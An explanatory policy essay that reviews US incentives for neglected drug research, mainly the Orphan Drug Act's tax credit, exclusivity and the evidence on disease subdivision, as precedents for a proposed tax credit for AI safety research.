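# Incentives for neglected drug research as precedents for subsidizing AI safety research

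## Why some useful research is underpaid, and the two ways to pay for it

Governments pay drug companies in several ways for research that patients need but that ordinary sales would not repay. The United States began in 1983 with the Orphan Drug Act, which encourages drugs for rare diseases, and later added schemes for tropical diseases, for testing medicines in children and for new antibiotics. Economists treat these schemes as part of innovation policy, because the same problem arises wherever those who pay for research collect only part of its value. Legal scholars have recently proposed extending the orphan drug scheme to AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems under control and prevent them from doing serious harm.

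A company deciding whether to start a research project compares the cost with what it expects to earn from the result, so it leaves out benefits to anyone who doesn't pay it. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank that works on poverty and aid, cites an estimate that the capacity to make COVID-19 vaccines was worth about $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40. Firms still developed those vaccines, and buyers usually value what they buy at more than its price, so such a gap doesn't by itself show that research went undone. The problem arises when the developer's share of the value is too small to cover the cost of development, including failed attempts.

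Drugs are expensive to develop. The economist Grabowski's *Increasing R&D incentives for neglected diseases* reports average direct spending of more than $400 million (in 2000 dollars) for each new drug that reached the US market in the late 1990s. The figure doubles when he and his co-authors add the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Earnings also vary widely, and only about three in ten of the new drugs launched in the early 1990s earned enough to cover the average cost of developing one.

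### Why sales fall short

Much of the cost of a drug stays the same however many people have the disease. A cost of $400 million, for example, comes to $40 per patient if ten million people have the disease, but $4,000 if only 100,000 do. Kesselheim (2010) observes in *Innovation and the Orphan Drug Act, 1983-2009* that companies may develop treatments slowly or not at all when there are too few patients to repay the investment. A drug for a rare disease can still repay it if somebody will pay a high price. Grabowski's example is Ceredase, a treatment for the inherited disorder Gaucher's disease. It could cost more than $100,000 a year at the start of treatment, and US public and private insurers covered it.

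Patients in poor countries have no such insurer. Malaria and tuberculosis afflict millions of people, but when Grabowski wrote, many of the affected countries spent as little as $2 per person per year on health care. The economist Michael Kremer notes that most vaccines sold in developing countries cost pennies a dose, a tiny fraction of their social value, and that the poorest countries typically don't buy newer, patented vaccines at all. Vaccines also protect people who never receive them, and a manufacturer can't bill those people. CGD adds that a few large buyers, usually governments, can use their bargaining power to push the price below what would repay the cost of invention.

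Competitors can also copy a drug cheaply, because most of the expense lies in finding the compound and proving that it works. Once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, has accepted that proof, a rival could make the same molecule for a small fraction of the original cost. Patents exist to prevent this, and drug companies are unusually dependent on them. Grabowski cites a survey of research chiefs which found that, without patent protection, drug companies would not have developed 60 percent of the innovations they brought to market in 1981–83. In another survey, product patents scored 6.5 out of 7 for importance in pharmaceuticals, against 3.4 in computers. Once a compound's patent has run out, evidence that it treats a second disease may be worth a great deal to patients but very little to whoever pays for the trial.

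Antibiotics are unprofitable for a different reason. The more doctors use one, the more chances bacteria have to evolve resistance to it, so the best medical use of a powerful new antibiotic is often to reserve it for infections that nothing else cures. Hospitals want the drug to be available, but its maker earns money on the doses sold, and careful doctors keep sales low while the patent runs down.

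### How a drug reaches the US market

Before testing a drug in people, a company sends the FDA its animal data and trial plans, which the agency has 30 days to review. *Step 3*, an FDA public guide to clinical research, describes the usual sequence of trials that follows. Phase 1 trials test the drug in 20 to 100 people for several months, mainly to find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects. Phase 2 trials enroll up to several hundred patients and can last two years. Phase 3 trials enroll 300 to 3,000, run for one to four years, and test whether the drug benefits its intended patients.

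Most drugs fail during clinical trials. The FDA says that about 70 percent move on from phase 1, 33 percent from phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent from phase 3. Multiplying those percentages gives an overall success rate of 6 or 7 percent, well below the 20 percent or so that Grabowski reports. The two figures are hard to reconcile because the FDA does not date its percentages, but either one means that a company has to plan for failure. Grabowski puts the average time from first human trial to approval at nine years.

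The FDA approves a drug for particular diseases or groups of patients, called indications. Doctors may generally prescribe the drug for something else if they judge it appropriate, which is called off-label use. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* gives the example of a chemotherapy approved for one type of cancer that doctors use to treat another. Off-label prescribing is common. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for the US Congress, cites estimates ranging from 12 percent of prescriptions in a study of Canadian primary care clinics to 38 percent in a statistical model of US doctors' offices.

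Off-label use complicates paying for research by indication. A company can win approval to treat a small group of patients and then sell the drug to a larger one, although several companies have paid heavily to settle claims that they promoted off-label uses. Bodie points out that once doctors have adopted a new use, the company may see no point in paying for trials to establish whether it works.

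Patents and exclusivity can both keep competitors away from an approved drug. The US Patent and Trademark Office grants patents, which now last 20 years from the date of application. The FDA grants exclusivity, a fixed period after approval during which it will not approve certain competing versions. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity*, this period is five years for a new chemical entity (roughly, a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before) and seven for an orphan drug.

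A drug's patent and its exclusivity can run at the same time, and the one that ends first may then add nothing. Suppose a company applies for a patent as human trials begin and wins approval nine years later. The patent has eleven years left, so the seven years of exclusivity run out first. For an old compound with no patent, those seven years may be the only protection.

The FDA also aims to decide on applications within six months under priority review, compared with ten under standard review. Priority review is reserved for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment, diagnosis or prevention of a serious condition. According to the FDA's *Priority Review*, it does not change the length of the trials or the quality of evidence required. A company that gets it may be able to start selling its drug about four months sooner.

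### Push and pull

A push incentive, usually a grant or tax credit, lowers the cost of research whether or not the research succeeds. A pull incentive is a reward that the funder gives only when research yields a defined result, such as an approved drug. The reward may be cash, a guaranteed purchase or a legal privilege like exclusivity. In the Statecraft interview *How to Shape a Market*, the economist Christopher Snyder describes push funding as payment for attempts and pull funding as a promise of payment for success. He points out that the ordinary commercial market is the most familiar pull incentive. Many schemes, including the Orphan Drug Act, combine push and pull.

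A simple example, which ignores tax and the delay before revenue arrives, shows how each way of paying changes a company's decision. A project costs $200 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. Success would bring in $600 million, so the expected revenue is $120 million. The company would expect to lose $80 million, so it doesn't take on the project.

A 50 percent credit cuts the company's cost to $100 million, which gives the project an expected profit of $20 million. A $400 million reward for success instead raises the payoff from $600 million to $1 billion. A one-in-five chance of that payoff is worth $200 million, which equals the project's full cost without the credit. If success would earn only $300 million, the 50 percent credit would not be enough.

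| Case | Company's cost | Expected revenue, with any reward | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success earns $600m, no subsidy | $200m | $120m | −$80m |
| Success earns $600m, 50% credit | $100m | $120m | +$20m |
| Success earns $600m, $400m reward | $200m | $200m | 0 |
| Success earns $300m, no subsidy | $200m | $60m | −$140m |
| Success earns $300m, 50% credit | $100m | $60m | −$40m |
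| Success earns $300m, $700m reward | $200m | $200m | 0 |

Drugs for tropical diseases are roughly in the position of the $300 million case. They already qualified for the US orphan drug credit, but by Grabowski's count they made up only twelve of the 238 orphan approvals by July 2003. A credit for half the cost doesn't help much when a drug will bring in hardly any revenue.

Pull incentives are not cheaper on average, even though the funder pays nothing for failure. In the $600 million case, the funder pays the $400 million reward one time in five, which averages $80 million. A 40 percent credit would also cost $80 million and bring the company to break-even. The schemes differ in who carries the risk. The government spends the credit even if the drug fails, whereas with the reward the company must find the whole $200 million itself and will probably lose it. That is a serious obstacle for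 a small firm, and Grabowski's research suggests that cash on hand matters to large firms too, since about a quarter of any change in a drug company's cash flow went into research. In practice, the reward would have to be larger than $400 million because it would arrive years after the spending.

The case for pull funding rests more on information. Kremer argues for using such rewards in the later, applied stages of research, because a company paid only for a working product has good reason to drop projects it privately doubts. CGD recommends them when the funder knows what it wants but not who is best placed to make it. But the funder has to describe the product and set the price before it exists, and Snyder concedes that firms know their costs better than any funder and have a strong reason to overstate them.

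### Paying for research that would have happened anyway

Now suppose success would earn $1.2 billion. Expected revenue would then be $240 million, so the company would do the research without help, and a 50 percent credit would give it $100 million without changing its decision. Additionality is the share of subsidized research that would not have happened without the subsidy, and for this project it is zero.

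A subsidy costs much more than it appears to when additionality is low. A government might pay $1 billion in credits on ten projects that cost $200 million each. If companies would have carried out six of the ten anyway, additionality is 40 percent and each extra project costs the public $250 million. If one project in five succeeds, each extra drug costs $1.25 billion in credits.

Additionality is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the money. Even Grabowski, who thinks the Orphan Drug Act worked, grants that the obvious method, counting drugs before and after a new law, does not prove causation. The history of the advance market commitment shows how much additionality can matter. An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it or subsidize its purchase from any supplier that meets the stated requirements.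 Five governments and the Gates Foundation launched the first in 2009, with $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a cause of pneumonia and meningitis. CGD reports that by 2020 the vaccines supported by the commitment had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

Snyder, who helped design that commitment, does not credit it with the vaccine's development. Companies were already working on an improved version for rich countries, where the earlier one sold for $180 per course, and he thinks they would likely have finished the research regardless. The money may have helped the vaccine reach poor countries sooner. Snyder and his co-authors compared its spread there with that of a rotavirus vaccine, on which Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for those countries, spent a similar amount without an advance market commitment. The pneumococcal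 vaccine spread about five years faster. As Snyder says, this compares only two vaccines, so it is weak evidence about the design. But the disease was killing up to a million young children a year, so a five-year difference matters.

The choice of disease made low additionality likely from the start. Early advocates had malaria in mind, but a malaria vaccine was a much harder scientific problem, and the planners wanted a pilot with a good chance of visible success. Companies are also most likely to finish research without help when it is close to success.

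Relabeling means deliberately describing work that would have happened anyway so that it qualifies for a subsidy. A company that was going to spend $200 million on a drug for a common disease might present $50 million of that as research on a rare one and claim a 50 percent credit on it. The company gains $25 million and the official count of rare-disease research goes up by $50 million, but the research itself doesn't change. Additionality can also be low when everyone describes the work accurately, as with the pneumococcal vaccine. The two problems need different remedies, because an auditor may catch a false description but can't easily find out what an honest company would have done without the money.

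AI safety research may be underpaid for similar reasons. The legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies keep the rewards of more powerful systems while society bears the most serious risks. Arbel (2026) adds in *Catalytic Regulation* that competitors can freely use the safety techniques a company shares. The two scholars propose a tax credit for safety research, and Arbel calls the Orphan Drug Act a blueprint for it.

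## The Orphan Drug Act: which provisions brought forth new drugs

The Orphan Drug Act, which Arbel calls a blueprint, gives companies several benefits at once, so it is hard to tell which of them produced new drugs. Congress passed it in 1983 after patient groups complained that hardly any drugs existed for rare diseases. Arno, Bonuck and Davis, in *Rare Diseases, Drug Development, and AIDS*, put the total at about 5,000 such diseases and more than 20 million American patients.

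### What the Act provides

A company first asks the FDA for an orphan designation, the agency's finding that a drug is intended for a rare disease. The company has to describe the drug and show how many people have the disease, but it doesn't have to prove that the drug works. *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* (Seoane-Vazquez et al., 2008) counted 1,793 designations by the end of 2007 and only 322 approvals.

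The Act's main push incentive is a tax credit for clinical trials of designated drugs. The credit was 50 percent of trial spending until the end of 2017 and has been 25 percent since. A young company with no profits has no tax to reduce, though it can save the credit for up to 20 years. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a $50 million credit that it can't use for ten years is worth about $23 million today. For such a company, the credit is partly a reward for success, because the company may never be able to use it if all its drugs fail.

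The pull incentive is seven years of exclusivity, during which the FDA may not approve another company's version of the same drug for the same rare disease. The FDA may still approve a different drug for that disease, or the same drug for a different disease.

The FDA also advises companies on trial design, waives its application fees for orphan drugs and gives grants for clinical research. It makes only 12 to 15 grants a year, to university researchers as well as companies, while orphan designations averaged about 70 a year up to 2007. The grants can therefore explain only a small part of the activity, although they may matter a lot to a university group that has no tax to offset. Economists have concentrated on the tax credit and market exclusivity.

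### From proof of unprofitability to a patient count

The 1983 Act defined a rare disease as one so uncommon that a company could not reasonably expect to recover the cost of a drug for it from US sales. This was an attempt to secure additionality directly, by helping only drugs the market would not support. Hardly any companies used the provision, and the FDA granted only one designation in 1983. The economist Wesley Yin notes that observers blamed the difficulty and cost of proving that a drug would lose money. A company would have had to forecast the price and sales of a product that might be years from approval, and then persuade a regulator that those sales would not cover its cost.

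Congress changed the definition in 1984 to any disease with fewer than 200,000 US patients. The FDA granted 40 designations that year and 48 the next. A company can estimate patient numbers from published medical studies without discussing its finances. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) quotes federal inspectors who called the number an arbitrary ceiling, based on estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. The number has stayed the same while the US population has grown by more than 90 million. Drugs for more common diseases can still qualify under the old test.

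The jump in designations is good but not conclusive evidence that the 1983 test was deterring companies, because some of the increase would probably have come anyway as the new scheme became better known. Yin's counts of new clinical trials show a similar jump. Companies started 16 trials for long-recognized rare diseases in 1983 and 38 in 1984, while trials for somewhat more common diseases fell from 24 to 22. Since Congress changed the rule during 1984, some of those 38 trials must have begun under the old one.

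Congress used a simple test for eligibility based on the number of patients. The test attracted companies, but it also admitted drugs that would have been profitable without help, because the number of patients is only a rough guide to profit. A disease with 150,000 well-insured patients can be an excellent market.

### How much the credit takes off the cost of a trial

A company can normally deduct its trial spending from its taxable income. Section 280C of the Internal Revenue Code reduces that deduction by the amount of the credit, so that the company doesn't get two tax breaks on the same dollar. Suppose the credit rate is *c* and the corporate tax rate is *t*. For each dollar of trial spending, the company receives *c* through the credit and saves *t*(1 − *c*) through the deduction that remains. Its after-tax cost is

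1 − *c* − *t*(1 − *c*) = (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*).

The 2017 tax law halved the credit rate and cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent. The lower tax rate made every remaining deduction worth less. The table applies the formula to a $100 million trial, assuming the company owes enough tax to use the credit and the deduction immediately.

| | Up to 2017 | From 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rate | 50% | 25% |
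| Corporate tax rate | 35% | 21% |
| After-tax cost without the credit | $65m | $79m |
| After-tax cost with the credit | $32.5m | $59.25m |
| Expected pre-tax revenue needed to cover the trial | $50m | $75m |

The 82 percent rise in after-tax cost overstates the loss of incentive, because the lower tax rate also lets a company keep 79 cents of each dollar it earns, up from 65. If the same rate applies to costs and revenue, it cancels out, and the revenue needed to cover the trial rises by 50 percent, from $50 million to $75 million. That is still a large increase for a project that was barely worth doing.

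The credit also covers only human trials, which Yin puts at about two-thirds of a drug's total cost, so even the 50 percent credit paid for at most a third.

### How many new trials followed

How much orphan drug approvals rose after the Act depends heavily on what one counts. Supporters often compare the number of orphan drugs before and after it. According to Bagley and colleagues, the FDA approved ten in the decade before 1983 and 274 in the decade from 2006 to 2015. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues cite an estimate that 58 new drugs approved between 1967 and 1983 could have qualified as orphan drugs, or between three and four a year. The 322 approvals from 1983 to 2007 come to about 13 a year, nearly four times the earlier rate, but they include new uses of older drugs. Only 115 contained a new active ingredient, or between four and five a year, which is perhaps a third above the earlier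 rate. That count leaves out most biological drugs.

Research on other diseases was growing too, so Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, tried to separate the Act's effect from the general growth. He used a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases that a nonprofit organization published shortly after the Act passed. The list hardly changed afterwards, so companies couldn't enlarge it by defining new, narrower diseases. Of these diseases, 1,023 had fewer than 200,000 US patients throughout the study and 148 had more throughout. He used trade journals to count the new trials that companies started for each disease each year from 1981 to 1994.

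Companies started an average of 11 trials a year for the rare diseases before 1984 and 72 a year afterwards. But trials for the 148 more common diseases also rose, from 19 a year to 70. If trials for the rare diseases had grown at the same rate, companies would have started about 41 a year. On this rough calculation, the Act accounts for about half of the increase in rare-disease trials. Yin, using a statistical model that makes the comparison disease by disease, estimates that the Act raised the rate of new trials by 68 percent. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 percent to about 180 percent.

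The 68 percent may also overstate the Act's effect, for two reasons. First, Yin had only three years of data from before the 1984 change, and trials for rare diseases were already growing faster in that period. They rose from 7 in 1981 to 16 in 1983, while trials for more common diseases rose from 15 to 24. These numbers are small, but part of the 68 percent may reflect that earlier trend. Second, some companies may have moved money from more common diseases to rare ones. Each trial moved this way would add to the rare-disease count and subtract from the other.

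Yin also ran a test that doesn't depend on the early 1980s. Six diseases, including AIDS and multiple sclerosis, grew past the 200,000-patient threshold during his study and lost their eligibility at different times. New trials for them then fell by about 30 percent relative to the larger rare diseases. The drop supports the view that the incentives mattered, although six diseases is a small sample, and companies started more trials for narrower forms of these diseases, which still qualified.

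The increase seems to have lasted better for the more common of the rare diseases. In the first three years, new trials for rare diseases ran 182 percent above the level the comparison would predict, but the excess later dropped to about 55 percent. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, it fell from about 167 percent to about 40 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For diseases with between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, it began at about 350 percent and stayed above 200 percent. However, this second group included only nine diseases, and Yin could not statistically rule out that the two groups had responded alike.

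Yin attributes the brief response to compounds that companies already had. These might have helped patients with very rare diseases, but companies had not thought them worth testing until the Act made it worthwhile to finish developing them. Consistent with this account, Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues report that the FDA's orphan drug office had 15 commitments from sponsors to submit orphan drugs for approval before the Act passed. Finishing shelved drugs can help patients a great deal, but companies have a limited supply of them.

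*Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin 2008), the published version of the study, again found a sustained increase only for the more common rare diseases. Yin's explanation is that a tax credit has less effect when a drug can earn little revenue, which was also the problem with tropical diseases.

*Does Misery Love Company*, by Lichtenberg and Waldfogel, examines patient outcomes. Companies develop more drugs for common diseases, so patients benefit when more people share their condition. Lichtenberg and Waldfogel found this pattern both before and after 1983, but the link between market size and patient welfare appeared to weaken after the Act. Drug use and longevity increased more for conditions where patients used orphan drugs heavily.

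The result matters because trials help patients only if they lead to treatment. But conditions with heavy orphan drug use are ones for which somebody found a drug, and scientific progress may have made that possible even without a subsidy. Orphan drugs probably helped people, but the result is weaker evidence that the Act caused those drugs to exist.

### The credit against exclusivity

Yin attributes the increase in trials to the tax credit. He leaves exclusivity out of his model, arguing that most orphan drugs could be patented and so gained little from it. But both benefits have the same 200,000-patient threshold, so comparing diseases above and below it can't separate their effects. The 68 percent increase is therefore an estimate of the whole Act's effect.

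Exclusivity may also have mattered more in Yin's period than he allows. Some drugs had gone undeveloped because nobody could patent them, and for those, a promise of seven years without copies may have mattered as much as a cheaper trial. Bagley and colleagues cite research which found that exclusivity outlasted the patents on half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, 35 percent of those approved from 1995 to 2004, and 18 percent of those approved from 2005 to 2014. They caution that some of the later patents may be weak ones that a competitor could get around.

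Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues measured how much protection orphan exclusivity added for 99 orphan drugs approved between 1983 and 2007. On average, the last patent or exclusivity period on each drug would expire 11.7 years after approval, only 0.8 years later than it would have without orphan exclusivity.

That average is small partly because all 99 drugs had new active ingredients and would generally have received five years of exclusivity anyway. The Act therefore adds only two years for a new drug with no patent. An old compound that nobody can patent could gain more, but the average excludes such compounds.

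Even when exclusivity outlasts every patent, it is valuable only if a competitor would otherwise enter the market, and often none would. Bagley and colleagues found that among drugs on the market for at least seven years, about half of ordinary brand-name drugs faced a generic competitor, compared with 27 percent of orphan drugs. A generic company that enters a tiny market has few sales to win and can expect the original maker to cut its price. Among the orphan drugs in the study by Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues that did face generic competition, the competitors arrived an average of 4.4 years after orphan exclusivity ended. Three faced generic competition as soon as exclusivity ended, so it probably did hold competitors back in a few cases.

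Those cases can be worth a lot of money. KEI, an advocacy group, gives the example of Protropin, a growth hormone that Genentech sold as an orphan drug and that had US sales of $157 million in 1990. Genentech argued for a broad interpretation of its exclusivity, but Lilly was still able to sell a slightly different growth hormone as an orphan drug.

Amifampridine shows how exclusivity can affect an old compound. It treats Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome, a rare disorder that weakens the muscles. Scientists discovered the drug in the 1970s, and doctors prescribed it off-label for about 30 years before companies ran formal trials. After it was approved in Europe, its price there rose from $1,600 to $60,000 a year. In the United States, the FDA approved Catalyst Pharmaceuticals' version for adults, and Catalyst sued after the agency approved a competitor's version for children.

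In *Catalyst v. Becerra* (2021), a federal appeals court held that orphan exclusivity covered the entire disease, and it struck down the approval of a competing version of the drug for children. Wilson Sonsini's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the FDA withdrew that approval but refused to apply the court's reading to other drugs, and that Congress sided with the agency in February 2026. Exclusivity now blocks a competing version of a drug only for the "same approved use or indication" within the disease. The change also applies to drugs the FDA approved earlier.

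The narrower rule makes exclusivity less valuable to the first company to win approval. Doctors may prescribe a competitor's version approved for children to adults off-label, so the competitor can take some of the protected sales. But under the court's reading, a company that had tested a drug only in adults could have kept competitors' versions for children off the market for seven years, which would have been a strange result for a law meant to encourage research.

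Taxpayers pay for the credit, whereas exclusivity keeps prices high, so people with private insurance pay for it through their premiums. Patients with rare diseases may pay again through their share of the drug's price. Bagley and colleagues think this sometimes makes the credit the better instrument. The government can also recover a credit if the drug is very profitable. Ending exclusivity early is less effective because generic companies need to know in advance when they may enter the market. Japan already requires companies to repay its research subsidies once a drug's annual sales pass 100 million yen. *The US Orphan Drug Act* (*Health Policy*, 2010) also recommends repayment for profitable drugs but would keep the seven years of exclusivity.

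The tax credit probably does more than exclusivity to encourage development of a typical new drug with a strong patent, because it lowers the cost of every qualifying trial, while exclusivity often adds no protection beyond the patent. For unpatented compounds, exclusivity may well matter more. No study described here measures the two effects separately, so both judgments are based on how the incentives work, not on observed differences in research.

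### High prices and better genetics

Many other changes after 1983 would have encouraged research on rare diseases. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues mention the growth of the biotechnology industry, federal grants to small companies, faster FDA reviews and stronger patient groups. Yin's comparison controls for anything that helped rare and more common diseases equally, but not for changes that helped rare diseases more, as the growth of biotechnology may have done.

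The most important change since then has been in prices. Bagley and colleagues report that the median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year in 2015, almost 20 times as much as the median non-orphan drug. Kalydeco treats cystic fibrosis, a disease that affects about 30,000 Americans, but it works only for a mutation found in 4 or 5 percent of patients. It brought in $700 million in 2016. At one large US health plan, orphan drugs' share of brand-name drug spending rose from 7 percent between 1995 and 2005 to 21 percent between 2006 and 2016.

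Better genetics has made it easier to find drugs for small groups of patients. The FDA granted fewer than 100 orphan designations a year until 2003, when scientists completed the Human Genome Project. The number then climbed to 476 in 2017. The tax credit stayed at 50 percent and exclusivity at seven years during that period, so a more generous law can't explain the increase. The Act may still have contributed, since a fixed credit will support more projects when research yields more candidates. But a great deal of the increase came from scientific progress, so the Act can't be credited with all of today's orphan drugs.

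Bagley and colleagues conclude that many orphan drugs would now be profitable without the Act, although they accept that companies would develop fewer in total. Their argument about prices is persuasive for a drug like Kalydeco. It applies less to diseases that still have no drug, because companies choose to develop drugs they expect to sell at high prices. At $100,000 a year, a drug with 5,000 patients brings in $500 million annually, but one with 500 patients brings in only $50 million. By 2007 the FDA had approved orphan drugs for only 238 diseases and conditions, while the National Institutes of Health listed nearly 7,000 rare ones.

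### What happened when Congress cut the credit

The cut in the credit from 50 to 25 percent should be a useful test of these arguments. If many projects depended on the credit, research on rare diseases should have fallen behind other research after 2017, whereas the cut should have made little difference if most orphan drugs now pay for themselves.

The evidence is too weak to show whether cutting the orphan drug tax credit reduced drug development. In *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline*, a master's thesis at Emory University, Yang (2022) compared changes in the number of drugs in development before and after the cut. Yang found that the cut was associated with fewer orphan drug candidates, but the association was not statistically significant, the sample was small, and the period was short. This result is compatible with no effect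 and also with a fairly serious one.

The cut to the orphan drug tax credit would be hard to study even with more data. Drug development takes so long that a company with a drug in late trials in 2018 would probably have finished them even at the lower credit rate. Any damage would show up first in projects that companies never started. The same tax law also changed the corporate tax rate, which affected companies' cash and their other investments.

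The credit had become expensive by then. In 2006, Yin cited federal projections that it would cost nearly $1 billion over the following ten years. The Treasury estimated that companies claimed $2.3 billion in 2017 alone, which implies $4.6 billion of qualifying trials at the 50 percent rate then in force. The same trials would earn $1.15 billion in credits at today's rate. The Treasury's current revenue loss depends on how much trial spending has grown since 2017.

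A bill in the House of Representatives would restore the 50 percent rate. Its sponsors introduced it in February 2025, and it went to the Ways and Means Committee the same day, according to *Cameron's Law* (2025), an entry on the legislation tracker Congress Docket. It had not advanced further by June 2026. With the corporate tax rate at 21 percent, the bill would lower the after-tax cost of a $100 million trial from $59.25 million to $39.5 million. It would also double the credit on every trial companies already run at the 25 percent rate.

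## How common-disease drugs came to collect orphan benefits

Some drugs that qualify for the orphan tax credit earn most of their revenue from common diseases. To get the credit for such a drug, a company can divide a common disease into subgroups and seek approval for a subgroup with fewer than 200,000 patients. It can also win approval for a rare disease first and a common one later, or add a rare-disease approval to a drug that already sells widely. Researchers call a drug a partial orphan if the FDA has approved it for at least one rare disease and at least one common one.

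These strategies are not necessarily abuses. Some drugs work in only some patients with a disease, and a trial of an old drug can help patients with a rare disease who had no proven treatment. Whether the public gets good value depends on how much research the benefits prompted and whether they also raise the company's earnings from common diseases.

### Dividing a common disease

Yin's 2006 study of the Act gives the example of Spheramine, a Parkinson's treatment from Titan Pharmaceuticals. Parkinson's is too common to qualify, but fewer than 200,000 Americans are in its late stages, and the FDA granted Spheramine an orphan designation for that group. If the drug also helped patients at earlier stages, Titan could claim the tax credit on trials in late-stage patients and then rely on doctors to prescribe it off-label to the rest. Yin presents no evidence that Titan planned this.

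The FDA's records listed 1,228 orphan designations by June 2003. Of these, 496 were for subgroups of a disease, including 286 where the disease as a whole was too common to qualify. Yin uses "balkanization" to mean artificial subdivision, in which a company seeks approval for fewer than 200,000 patients although the drug could help more. Outsiders can't see what the company expects of a drug, so Yin worked out where artificial subdivision would be profitable and looked for signs of it there.

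Suppose the credit saves a company $50 million on its trials, and each patient is worth $1,000 in profit over the life of the drug. Suppose also that the company loses 40 percent of the possible sales outside the approved group because it may not advertise off-label uses. If 300,000 people have the disease and the approved group is 200,000, the company gives up $40 million in profit on the other 100,000 to gain $50 million, so dividing the disease is profitable. If 600,000 people have it, the company gives up $160 million and does better to seek approval for the whole disease. With these numbers, dividing the disease stops being profitable at 325,000 patients.

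A company has no reason to divide a disease that already has fewer than 200,000 patients, because it can get the credit anyway. Artificial subdivision should therefore be most common among diseases a little above the threshold.

### Yin's evidence

The six diseases that outgrew the threshold provide the most direct test. After these diseases lost eligibility, companies started fewer trials for them as a whole but 285 percent more trials for subgroups that still qualified. Only three of the six had any subgroup trials, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 75 to 750 percent. Even the low end is a large increase, and advances in medical knowledge are unlikely to explain it, because they would have had to coincide with each disease's loss of eligibility.

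Yin then compared common diseases with different numbers of patients. After the Act, subgroup trials for diseases with between 200,000 and 500,000 patients rose by 462 percent relative to those for more common diseases. The share of a disease's trials that were for subgroups also rose around the 200,000 threshold and fell steadily beyond 500,000 patients, as his theory predicts. The underlying numbers are small, with companies starting two trials for subgroups of common diseases in 1983, seven in 1984 and 36 in 1994.

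Subgroup trials for rare diseases increased later. Companies never started more than four in a year before 1990, when they started 14. Yin argues that it takes years to identify a genuine subtype and develop a drug for it, which would explain the delay. The immediate increase among common diseases looks more like a change in how companies described their work. But doctors already recognized some subgroups, such as patients with relapsing multiple sclerosis, and companies could have started work on those quickly.

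Artificial subdivision makes sense only if doctors go on to prescribe the drug to patients outside the approved group. Yin looked for 240 approved orphan drugs in a national survey of visits to doctors in 2002. Doctors prescribed the drugs for subgroups of common diseases about 3.2 times as often as those for long-recognized rare diseases, after he allowed for the number of patients each approval covered. (He describes this as 319 percent more often, but a ratio of 3.19 means 219 percent more.)

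The prescription survey often did not identify the patient's disease precisely enough to show which prescriptions were off-label, and 142 of the 240 drugs did not appear in it. A drug that patients take at home for years will also appear in a survey of office visits more often than one that hospitals give, even if doctors never prescribe either off-label.

Yin also found that drugs for subgroups of common diseases were 33 percentage points less likely than drugs for long-recognized rare diseases to contain a new active ingredient, and 22 points less likely to get priority review. The first difference proves little by itself, because better targeting may require adapting an old drug for patients who can't tolerate it. But such a drug should still be a candidate for priority review, since it would help patients whom existing treatments fail. Companies have no reason to divide rare diseases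 artificially, and drugs for subgroups of those diseases showed neither difference.

### Artificial subgroups or better targeting

The tests are good evidence that companies chose subgroups with the threshold in mind, but weaker evidence that the subgroups were artificial. When a disease such as multiple sclerosis becomes too common to qualify, a company can still claim the credit for a drug aimed at a medically distinct form of it. The credit makes that research cheaper relative to research on the whole disease, so trials would shift towards subgroups even if every subgroup were genuine.

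A seminar participant raised another difficulty with Yin's comparison. Suppose genuine subgroups tend to contain about 20 percent of a disease's patients. A subgroup of a disease with 500,000 patients would have 100,000 and qualify, but a subgroup of a disease with two million would have 400,000 and be too large. Genuine qualifying subgroups would then also be more common among diseases not far above the threshold. Yin replies that rare subgroups should be easier to find in a larger disease. That is plausible, but he does not measure how many genuine subgroups each disease has.

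One comparison also didn't clearly support Yin's argument. If companies were inventing subgroups to get the credit, subgroup trials should have grown faster among common diseases than among rare ones, but he found no statistically significant difference. The prescription data remain the best evidence that the drugs had wider markets than their approvals implied, but they can't show what a company knew when it applied for the designation.

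Yin nevertheless estimates how much artificial subdivision occurred. From his models, he attributes about 269 new trials up to 1994 to the Act. The table divides them into groups that don't overlap.

| Trials that Yin attributes to the Act | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Long-recognized rare diseases | 154 | 57% |
| Subgroups, not classed as artificial | 48 | 18% |
| Artificial subgroups, new research | 39 | 14% |
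| Artificial subgroups, relabeled research | 28 | 10% |

Artificial subgroups account for 67 trials, or 25 percent of the total. Yin considers this a minimum because his baseline was very common diseases, and companies may sometimes have divided those artificially too. If approved drugs followed the same pattern as trials, about 60 of the 240 orphan drugs then on the market would have gained orphan status through artificial subdivision. He thinks another 60 or so represented better targeting.

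The relabeling estimate is based only on diseases whose patient numbers had risen above the orphan threshold. Yin calculates that companies started about 30 fewer trials for those diseases as a whole and 28 more for their subgroups. He assumes that companies would have run those 28 trials without the Act and just described them more narrowly. He found no matching drop in whole-disease trials for other common diseases, so he counted no relabeling there. He regards the 10 percent estimate as a minimum.

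This calculation is stronger evidence that companies changed how they described their trials than that the credit led to no additional research. Trials for these diseases had qualified for the credit before the number of patients exceeded the threshold. Companies may have switched to subgroups to keep a subsidy their projects needed.

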